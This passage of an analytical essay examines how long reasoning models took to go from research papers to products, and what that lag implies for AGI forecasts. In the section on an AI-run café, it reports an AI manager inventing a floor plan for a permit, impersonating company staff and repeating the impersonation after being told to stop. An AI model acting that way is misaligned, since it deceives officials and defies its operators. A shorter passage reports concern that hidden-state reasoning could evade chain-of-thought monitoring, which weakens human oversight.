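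2. **Separate defaults from choices.** If the company switched the feature on for people, the figure mostly reflects the company's decision and may vanish when the company changes its mind. A choice is better evidence of demand, provided that people could also have chosen an ordinary model of similar quality.
3. **Check whether it is a share or a volume.** A volume can grow quickly while the share stays flat, as ChatGPT's paying users did. For a share, identify the unit as well, because users, requests and tokens can give very different answers.
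4. **Ask who reports it.** A seller has the best data and the strongest reason to pick a flattering figure. Look for the method and for an independent measurement, such as a poll. If there is neither, treat the figure as a claim by the company.

Here are the results for four of the figures above:

| Figure | Who is counted | Default or choice | Share or volume | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
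| 7% of free users, August 2025 | Free ChatGPT users on a given day | Mostly default | Share of users | OpenAI's chief executive |
| Over half of tokens, November 2025 | OpenRouter's customers | Choice, from a changing range of models | Share of tokens, including prompts | OpenRouter and an investment firm |
| 10 million weekly users, July 2026 | Users of OpenAI's two agents | Choice of agent; reasoning comes with it | Volume | OpenAI |
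| 36% used AI for work, late 2025 | US poll respondents who had used AI that week | Choice, but of any AI | Share of users | Epoch AI and a polling firm |

When reasoning models came into wide use depends on how wide use is defined. If it means more than half of the tokens that developers buy on OpenRouter, reasoning models had reached it by the end of November 2025. If it means use by half of ChatGPT's users on a given day, even Plus subscribers were far below that level in August 2025, and no published figure shows them reaching it since.

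## Calculating the lag, and the ways the figure goes wrong

Five possible start dates and four possible end dates give twenty different lags for the same idea. The table counts calendar months, so any figure can be off by up to a month.

| Start | To o1-preview, September 2024 | To R1, January 2025 | To GPT-5, August 2025 | To half of OpenRouter's tokens, by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive computation time, March 2016 | 102 | 106 | 113 | 116 |
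| Written rationales for algebra, May 2017 | 88 | 92 | 99 | 102 |
| Scratchpads, December 2021 | 33 | 37 | 44 | 47 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | 32 | 36 | 43 | 46 |
| Large model trained on its own right answers, November 2022 | 22 | 26 | 33 | 36 |

The last column gives upper limits, because Aubakirova and colleagues don't name the week in which reasoning models passed half of the traffic.

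The lags run from under two years to more than nine and a half. Most of the spread comes from the choice of start date, which changes the lag by up to 80 months, compared with 14 for the choice of end date. Without the two oldest start dates, the choice of start changes the lag by up to 11 months, slightly less than the choice of end.

The usual figure of "two years" is more than seven months too short for the dates people usually attach to it. Wei and colleagues posted their paper on chain-of-thought prompting in late January 2022, about 31 and a half months, or 2.6 years, before o1-preview. A lag of exactly two years would have to start in September 2022, after the "Let's think step by step" prompt (28 months before o1-preview) and before the DeepMind experiments by Uesato and colleagues (22 months). "About two years" fairly describes the time from those experiments to the first product,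 but few people who quote the figure have them in mind.

### Picking the start once the winner is known

Before OpenAI released o1, outsiders guessed how it worked, and each guess suggested a different origin. The online publication Every said that Strawberry, the model's code name, was trained through process supervision, which rewards each step. Others had guessed that it used a search algorithm. After DeepSeek published R1's recipe, rewarding correct final answers seemed the obvious origin.

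| Supposed method of o1 | Paper that becomes the origin | Months to o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from search, as in board games | Anthony and colleagues, May 2017 | 88 |
| Learning from its own right answers | Zelikman and colleagues, March 2022 | 30 |
| Rewards for each step | Lightman and colleagues, May 2023 | 16 |

Every row has the same product and release date. The rows differ only in their account of the product, and OpenAI still hasn't disclosed enough to show which account is right.

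December 2021, the start date that the evidence best supports, has a milder form of the same problem. In a few sentences about future work, the scratchpad paper proposed rewarding right answers. Papers make many such suggestions, and this one stands out because it turned out to be right. Someone choosing a suggestion to track in 2021 would have had no reason to prefer it. The best protection is to fix a rule first, such as using the earliest public description that another researcher could have acted on, and to accept whatever date the rule gives.

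### Public dates and private dates

Companies start work before anyone outside hears of it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research Bob McGrew says the company was beginning to experiment with computation at answering time around 2020, when it had just trained GPT-3, and "really started developing the idea of reasoning" in 2021. That was before the scratchpad paper, or at the latest about the same time. McGrew also recalls reading academic papers and recognising results OpenAI had found long before.

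A lag can run between two public events or between two private ones. Mixing the two gives numbers that answer no clear question:

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad paper (public) | o1-preview (public) | 33 |
| OpenAI starts on reasoning, 2021 (private) | Reported discovery, November 2023 (private) | 23 to 34 |
| Chain-of-thought paper (public) | Reported discovery, November 2023 (private) | 22 |
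| First experiments, 2020 (private) | o1-preview (public) | 45 to 56 |

The 22 months in the third row run from a Google paper to a press report about OpenAI, so they are poor support for "two years". The private dates are also weaker evidence, because McGrew was speaking from memory about a project he had helped to run, "the idea of reasoning" could cover many things, and the link between the 2023 discovery and o1 is unconfirmed.

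Comparisons between companies can go wrong in the same way. McGrew contrasts the years OpenAI spent on reasoning with the few months Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic needed to follow. The years cover OpenAI's private work, while the months run from its public announcement to its rivals' public releases. DeepSeek had published reinforcement learning work on mathematics in February 2024, so its work also began before that announcement. A better example of a private lag is McGrew's statement that the team already wanted the model to use tools while training o1. OpenAI first shipped that feature in o3, about seven months after the o1 preview.

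### A preview is not wide use

Access to o1-preview was very limited on 12 September 2024, the end date in the first column. According to OpenAI's product announcement (2024), Plus and Team subscribers could send it 30 messages a week, a limit that OpenAI raised to 50 five days later. Developers needed the highest usage tier to get access, and they could not yet have the model call their own tools. OpenAI promised free users the smaller o1-mini at some later date. It also expected GPT-4o to be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term. The episode description of The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's Jerry Tworek, calls o1 "a tech demo good at puzzles".

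September 2024 is still the right end date for measuring the time to a first product, because outsiders could buy and use the preview, but it is too early to mark when the idea changed how people work. Treating the preview as wide use shortens the lag by up to 14 months, even on the measure most favourable to reasoning models, which is tokens used on a marketplace for developers.

### One component is not the whole idea

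Graves's 2016 networks learned how many steps to compute, which is one part of what a reasoning model does. If the earliest work on any part can set the start date, there is no clear place to stop going back. Learning from scored attempts, another part, goes back at least to 1992, which would make the lag 32 years.

The same mistake can also produce a lag that is too short. Counting from DeepSeek's publication of GRPO in February 2024 gives a lag of eleven months to R1, but R1 could probably have been built without GRPO, since the older PPO worked nearly as well. The lag can be counted from a component's publication only if the product needed that component and nobody had already combined the others.

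### Three ideas that took other routes

All the lags so far are for an idea that succeeded, and people look up the dates of successes more often than those of disappointments. One way to check for this bias is to follow other ideas from the same period that had the same goal. Tree search over written thoughts, step-by-step reward models and reasoning in hidden states were all meant to help a model work through hard problems.

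**Tree search.** Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts in 2023. A program asks the model for several possible next steps, has it judge each one, drops the poor ones and continues from the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, here 4, 9, 10 and 13. Here is an invented first round:

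| Proposed step | Numbers left | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Maybe |
| 9 × 13 = 117 | 4, 10, 117 | Impossible |

The program expands the first branch, finds 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24, and stops. But the model was wrong to rate 10, 13 and 13 "maybe", because no combination of them makes 24. If it had been equally wrong about the first branch and rejected it, the program would have searched a dead end instead. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) identifies such unreliable judgements as the method's critical weakness.

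Tree search is still mainly a research method, and in 2026 researchers were working on its definitions and known faults. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes it in the terms of older search algorithms, partly because terms such as "reasoning step" have meant several different things. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) points out that existing versions take a predetermined number of steps, which is too many for some problems and too few for others. The usual argument for tree search, that a single chain can't recover from an early mistake, was a good one against the prompted chains of 2022. It is less persuasive for R1, which can correct itself within one chain, without a separate program to manage the branches. Tree search does still keep several candidate solutions side by side. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, neither a chain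 of thought nor a scratchpad does this.

**Step-by-step reward models** have survived in a supporting role. Researchers use them to prune branches in tree search, but DeepSeek kept them out of R1's reasoning training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 used them. If it did, they took 22 months to get from the 2022 experiments to a product; if it didn't, they may still not have reached one after 47. Uesato and colleagues also expected the steps themselves to matter in fields such as education, where a pupil needs sound reasoning as much as the right answer.

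Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes how a model could send its hidden state, the list of numbers that comes out of the top layer, straight back to the bottom layer instead of writing intermediate results as text. Universal Transformers did something close to this in 2018. The attraction is speed, since the model doesn't have to produce a long chain one token at a time.

For years this worked only on small models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier methods matched written steps on models the size of GPT-2, but fell behind above a billion parameters, and further behind as models grew. The paper's own method puts a fixed number of blank blocks between the question and the answer, one for each expected step. The model then passes over all the blocks together a few times, refining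 the numbers in them. For the cafeteria problem, training would push the first block towards "23 − 20 = 3" and the second towards "3 + 6 = 9". In use, the model writes only the answer.

On a model with 3 billion parameters, this came within one point of written steps on GSM8K, and the thinking phase was 2.5 times as fast, or 6.9 times when the written steps were full sentences. Fan and colleagues could also read most of the intended steps out of the hidden numbers. The result covers only maths problems and models of up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial models. The method also needs written steps to train on, which R1-Zero did not, and it uses the same number of blocks however hard the problem is. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, calls hidden-state reasoning a "fundamental paradigm change", a strong claim for a method that had only just caught up with written steps at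 this scale.

Ordinary models can also do some reasoning without writing anything down. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that frontier models can, in this way, do tasks that take people minutes, and that the length of those tasks has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

The best evidence of a commercial product is a press report. In early September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with a different architecture. TechCrunch called the technique "recurrent depth", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). The news alarmed people who rely on reading a model's chain of thought to catch bad intentions. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), said that if true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety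 to date".

If the report is right, hidden-state reasoning took 98 months to go from Universal Transformers to a product, or 126 months from Graves's paper. That paper is a reasonable starting point for Astra but a poor one for o1.

| Idea | Start | Position in October 2026 | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, trained on checked answers | December 2021 | Standard in commercial models | 33 |
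| Tree search over written thoughts | 2023 | Mainly a research method | At least 34, still running |
| Step-by-step reward models | November 2022 | Supporting part; role in o1 unknown | 22, or at least 47 |
| Reasoning in hidden states | July 2018 | One reported product | 98, if the report is right |

An average of only the finished lags would leave out tree search, which has no end date. The running lags can only get longer, so leaving them out makes ideas look faster than they are. The comparison is rough, since a stricter rule for hidden states, such as counting from the first proposal to train a looping language model on checked answers, would give a much later start. It also still favours ideas that survived, because all four had researchers working on them in 2026, and ideas that everyone dropped in 2023 are much harder to find.

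### Which figure to quote

| Question | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did the idea take to become a product? | Scratchpad paper, December 2021 | o1-preview | 33 months |
| How long after outsiders had good reason to believe in it? | Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | o1-preview | 32 months |
| How long after somebody had trained a large model in roughly the way that worked? | Uesato and colleagues, November 2022 | o1-preview | 22 months |
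| How long until anyone could download a strong version? | Scratchpad paper | R1 | 37 months |
| How long until developers used it for most of their tokens? | Scratchpad paper | Half of OpenRouter's traffic | 47 months at most |

The best single figure for the lag is 33 months, stated with its start and end dates. Nobody can yet calculate the lag until most people on ChatGPT use reasoning models, because the published shares are all below half.

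## What the case can and cannot show about AI timelines

Thirty-three months is short next to the eighteen-year average in Wissner-Gross's comparison, but forecasters draw different lessons from reasoning models. Most of their forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most knowledge work as well as people can. Some treat reasoning models as evidence that a new idea can now reach customers in under three years and spread to rival laboratories within months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) sees a simple recipe that took surprisingly long to develop. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, emphasise how few people used the models once they existed. These forecasters largely agree on the facts but disagree about how closely the ideas still needed for AGI will resemble the one behind reasoning models.

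### The argument for speed

In 2024 many commentators thought that progress in language models was levelling off. Then training on checked answers began to work, and four months after o1-preview DeepSeek showed that nearly the simplest version was enough. If such a simple version works, larger and more refined ones should work better. Models can also generate their own training material, since a program can pick out their correct solutions. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* connects a swing in forecasts in late 2024 and early 2025 with o1 and its successor, o3.

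Supporters of this view also point out that training on human ratings, chain-of-thought prompting, reasoning models and simple agents all appeared within a few years. They argue that at this rate of about one advance every year or two, a forecast for the next four years should include at least one more that nobody can name yet.

The count of past successes is the weakest part of the argument. It is made in hindsight, and the total depends on how finely one divides the successes. For example, it counts chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models separately, although the first was a step towards the second. The lag from idea to product is also measured only from when somebody states the idea, so it gives no information about how long the next good idea will take to appear.

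The speed of copying is better established, and Patel accepts it. The later essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) predicts that when one company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, people will work out the method by using the product, and rivals will soon match it. Rivals did this with o1 even though OpenAI hid its chains of thought. But fast copying mostly shows how quickly a leader loses its lead, and is much weaker evidence of how quickly the leader makes the next advance.

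### Patel's two years

Patel's June 2025 essay answers a forecast by two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. They expected that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an AI to do their taxes. It would search their email and orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form. Patel gives three reasons to bet against this:

- The AI might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and it would also have to process images, so each training attempt would cost a lot.
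- No large body of recorded computer use exists to train on, as the internet did for text.
- Innovations that look simple in hindsight take a long time to get right. Training a model on checkable maths and coding problems is an easy idea to state, but by his count OpenAI needed two years after launching GPT-4 to bring out o1.

He admits that it would be arrogant to call o1 easy, since it took debugging and abandoned alternatives to build. He argues that computer use should take more of both.

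His count of two years is a little high if it starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which was 18 months before o1-preview and 21 months before the full o1. But OpenAI must have had GPT-4 for some time before releasing it, so two years may be about right for the interval inside the company. Starting from GPT-4 suits his purpose better than starting from a paper, because the count then shows how long a company that already had a strong model took to make a simple recipe work.

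However, the corrected count weakens Patel's argument. Douglas and Bricken's forecast allowed about 19 months from the date of his essay, roughly the time between GPT-4 and o1, so the history alone doesn't contradict their forecast. Patel also needs computer use to be harder than maths, which he has to support with his other two reasons.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the two years cover having the idea, committing to it and implementing it, and that going from an idea known to work to a full implementation took about four months. He also thinks filing taxes breaks into short steps that are easy to check, such as pressing the right button. His four months match the time between o1-preview and R1, though DeepSeek had begun similar work earlier. Four months is a fair estimate for a lab following a proven approach, but a forecast of the first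 reliable tax agent also has to include the period when nobody knows which approach will work.

Two other replies mostly address Patel's forecasts rather than the count. Patel gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will be able to do a small firm's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. He compares AI computer use in 2025 with language models at the time of GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. He also gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as easily as a person does.

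Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that they hardly disagree about taxes. But he sees a 50% chance that AI will be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because he expects a superhuman AI programmer by about early 2028 and thinks that such programmers would speed up the research needed.

Like Patel, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects AI progress to become very fast around 2032, but he disagrees that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. He thinks people learn in much the same way, by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from a few examples, but Greenblatt considers these differences matters of degree and thinks AI is improving at both.

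### Few users in the first year

After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that hardly anyone had been using "thinking" models nearly a year after they appeared. They expect AI's effects on society to be gradual even if its abilities advance quickly, because benefits and harms come from deployment. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, as an example of how slowly institutions adapt.

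The ChatGPT figures seem to support Narayanan and Kapoor. Subscribers could easily pick a reasoning model from the menu, but few did. Use among free users rose sharply within days once GPT-5's router chose the model for them. The obstacle was largely the product's design, which OpenAI could change overnight on its own and later changed back. Narayanan and Kapoor regard GPT-5 as a success for this reason. The episode supports their distinction between models and products, but it is weak evidence for the slower obstacles that come later, such as laws and institutions.

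This case also could not easily count against their thesis. They say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it, because it doesn't depend on how fast abilities improve. They are developing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to detect when AI agents become capable enough to have large real-world effects. If agents pass that point and the effects still take many years to arrive, their thesis will look much stronger.

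By December 2025 Patel was openly calling the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for models that aren't good enough. He argues that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly, and that an AI with human abilities could read a company's files in minutes, so firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on it.

Patel's explanation for low use is incompatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's. Patel thinks better models would spread fast, while Narayanan and Kapoor think even much better models would spread slowly. Spending is a better test of these views than the ChatGPT shares, because most people's questions don't need a long chain of thought.

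Patel expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, along with significant progress on learning on the job. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded on 3 July, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together on track to be earning more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. This projection is based on very fast recent growth and may not hold. If it does, the revenue will have come years early and without the progress on learning, which would count somewhat against Patel's diagnosis. The growth would also be faster than one would expect from slow diffusion, although $200 billion is at most about 1% of the tens of trillions that knowledge workers earn, and spending on AI doesn't necessarily mean that the economy has changed.

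### What made this case easy

Reasoning models had several advantages that other ideas may lack. The table compares reasoning models with Patel's two test cases, using points from Patel, Mowshowitz and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a 2026 article on learning after release.

| | Reasoning models | Doing a small firm's taxes | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Strong chatbots, already on sale | The same models, less practised with screens | The same models, with parameters fixed at release |
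| Feedback for training | A program checks the answer at once | The full result comes after hours, though many steps are checkable | Occasional comments from people |
| Training material | Tens of thousands of problems with known answers | Little recorded computer use | Different for every employer |
| Hardware | Existing chips | Existing chips, with extra computation for images | Existing chips, at unknown cost |
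| Reaching customers | An app people already used | The same app, plus access to email and accounts | Earlier safety tests may no longer apply |

OpenAI didn't need a new factory, sales force or kind of customer to release o1. Most of the famous technologies of the past needed at least one of these, so a short lag for o1 doesn't suggest that AI has shortened the lag for technologies that depend on machinery, licences or new habits.

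The advantages make 33 months an unreliable estimate for a harder idea, which weakens the argument for speed. They also support Patel's view, since OpenAI still took at least 18 months after GPT-4 despite having them. The case is most useful for forecasting similar ideas, where a developer can train a model on automatic checks and deliver it through an existing product. Wiblin says METR and many others have found that the amount of feedback on success is the best predictor of where AI improves fastest.

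### Computer work in 2026

AI agents became useful about a year sooner than Wiblin had expected. In December 2025, programmers using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 began to report that they could leave it to work on substantial projects unsupervised. Wiblin had seen no progress on the obstacles sceptics had named, including learning on the job. He thinks more data and computation made mistakes at each step rare enough for long chains of steps to succeed.

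This was quick, but programming has the same advantages as the maths problems that o1 trained on. Doing a firm's taxes is less tidy, and four tests that Wiblin describes come closer to it:

| Test | What the AI does | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-defined tasks from 44 professions | Graders prefer a professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | Ends with about $10,000, against over $60,000 for a good human player |
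| AA-Briefcase | A month's work in fields such as product management | The best model completes everything in about 3% of tasks |
| Andon Labs' café in Stockholm | Manages a real café with two baristas | The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

The GDPval result is the most impressive but the least relevant, because the tasks are separate and clearly specified. AI systems also graded the recent results, while people graded the original tests in September 2025, when the best models beat professionals about 40% of the time. Models are improving at less tidy work too, since a year earlier they ended the vending machine test with only about $1,000.

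The café is the closest to Patel's example because it involved real paperwork. The AI manager, Mona, found an electricity supplier and applied to the police for outdoor seating, but it made up the floor plan in the application. It also posed as an Andon Labs employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. A tax agent that behaved like this would do more harm than good. The café's losses are weaker evidence, since most new cafés run by people also fail.

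None of the four tests involves an AI doing a firm's taxes, so they don't settle the bet. Douglas and Bricken's deadline is the end of 2026, and Patel gives even odds by 2028. Between December 2026 and March 2027, computer use will have taken as long since Patel's essay as o1 took after GPT-4. But poor computer-use agents already existed when he wrote it, so an earlier start date is just as defensible and would favour his claim that computer use is the harder problem. Wiblin says nobody has a good way to measure whether AI is closing the gap between tidy and messy work.

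### An extension or a new concept

Reasoning models largely extended existing methods, since the component methods were public by the end of 2022 and developers still had to show that they worked at scale. The short lag is therefore evidence of how quickly an idea can become a product when its parts already exist.

Learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, may not be that kind of idea. A model's parameters stay fixed after release, and training it on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Transformer reports that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in small networks more than 35 years ago. If removing it needs a new concept, o1 is the wrong comparison, because the relevant lag is already more than three decades long.

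Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gives a reason for doubt in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks this looks like a limitation that holds "until one day someone discovers a magic trick", and gives reinforcement learning on chains of thought as an example. But the main parts of that technique had been published about two years before o1 appeared.

Douglas predicted that researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The most discussed proposal, Google's Nested Learning of November 2025, updates some parameters quickly and others slowly, so that a model loses less old information as it learns. It was demonstrated with HOPE, a model with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Its lead researcher, Ali Behrouz, doubted that the method was enough by itself. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method wasn't a breakthrough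 and probably just makes a model forget a little less. He wants a system that gathers its own training data from new experiences, works out what problem it faces and learns without losing old skills.

Developers meanwhile rely on substitutes, such as having a model search stored notes, read very long documents, or use a small set of extra parameters trained for one purpose. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and longer contexts will make these substitutes quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, goes further in the Transformer article, expecting larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without a special solution.

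In December 2025 Patel predicted that companies would release something called continual learning within a year, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. In July 2026 Wiblin still saw no progress on the underlying problem, which fits Patel's forecast that it will last. His forecast of how much the problem will matter has done worse so far, since agents became useful without a solution. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) describes him as still preoccupied with the subject.

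### Whether AI will shorten the next lag

People did nearly all the research behind o1. If AI systems do much of the next round of research, future lags will be shorter than past ones, which is Kokotajlo's main point in reply. Mowshowitz likewise expects reasoning models to help find the next idea.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, and Wiblin examines it. The company says that Claude writes 80% of its merged code and that each employee now ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Choosing what to try is harder. In a set of cases where researchers later decided they had taken a wrong direction, an AI judge preferred Claude's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 20% where they thought they had chosen well.

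Anthropic's models improved unusually fast when the company introduced Claude Mythos, a much larger model. Progress returned to about its earlier rate over the next two months, although staff were using Mythos in their research. Two releases in two months are weak evidence either way. Computing power may limit progress more than programming does, since a company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

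A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of o1's 33 months went on writing and debugging code, and the other half on choosing directions and waiting for results. If AI makes the first half four times as fast and leaves the second alone, the lag becomes

33 × (0.5 + 0.5/4) ≈ 21 months

Even instant coding would leave a lag of 16.5 months. To reduce it to a few months, AI would also have to choose better experiments or need fewer of them.

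Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve the problem of learning. He also points out that companies still train models on individual skills such as making slides, which would be pointless if they expected models to pick up such skills on their own soon. Greenblatt thinks full automation of AI research will probably come before AI matches the best people at learning on the job, because companies can make up for slow learning with a lot of computation. No fully automated AI researcher exists yet to test either claim.

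### What one lag does to a wide forecast

Patel describes AGI forecasts as "very lognormal", meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The probability peaks in the near future and has a long tail. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a two-thirds chance of arriving between about 4 and 27 years from now. How far should a 33-month lag move this forecast?

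It depends on how much likelier a short lag is in a world where AGI comes within ten years than in a world where it comes later. Bayes' rule gives

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if AGI is soon) / (chance of the evidence if it is later)

If an idea like this one reaches a product within three years 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Seeing this happen once would raise even odds on the first world to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. If the whole timeline curve moves without changing shape, the median falls from 10 years to 7.8.

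This calculation treats the idea as if it had been picked in advance, but people noticed it because it succeeded. Suppose it was the quickest of four ideas researchers were pursuing. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds within three years is 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97% in the first world, where each has a 60% chance, and 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% in the second, where each has a 40% chance. The ratio drops to 1.12.

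| Evidence | Ratio | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 10 years |
| One quick idea, picked in advance | 1.5 | 60% | 7.8 years |
| At least one quick idea out of four | 1.12 | 53% | 9.3 years |
| One quick idea and one slow one | 1 | 50% | 10 years |
| One quick idea, if quick ideas are rare in a slow world (90% against 30%) | 3 | 75% | 5.1 years |

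The third row moves the median by about eight months, while the forecast's two-thirds range is more than twenty years wide. For comparison, Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year after weighing all the evidence from the first half of 2026.

The fourth row uses more of the record. Written steps with checked answers took under three years, and reasoning in hidden states took far longer. On these assumptions, the slow idea has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, which exactly cancels the quick idea's ratio. The other two ideas from the same period, tree search and step-by-step reward models, have no settled lag yet.

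Only the last row gives a large change, and it assumes that short lags would be rare if AGI were far off. The conditions that made o1 easy suggest that short lags would not be rare. A company with a strong model, a supply of checkable problems and millions of existing customers could probably ship such an idea quickly whether or not AGI is near. A quick result on a problem without those advantages, such as learning on the job, would be much better evidence that AGI is near.
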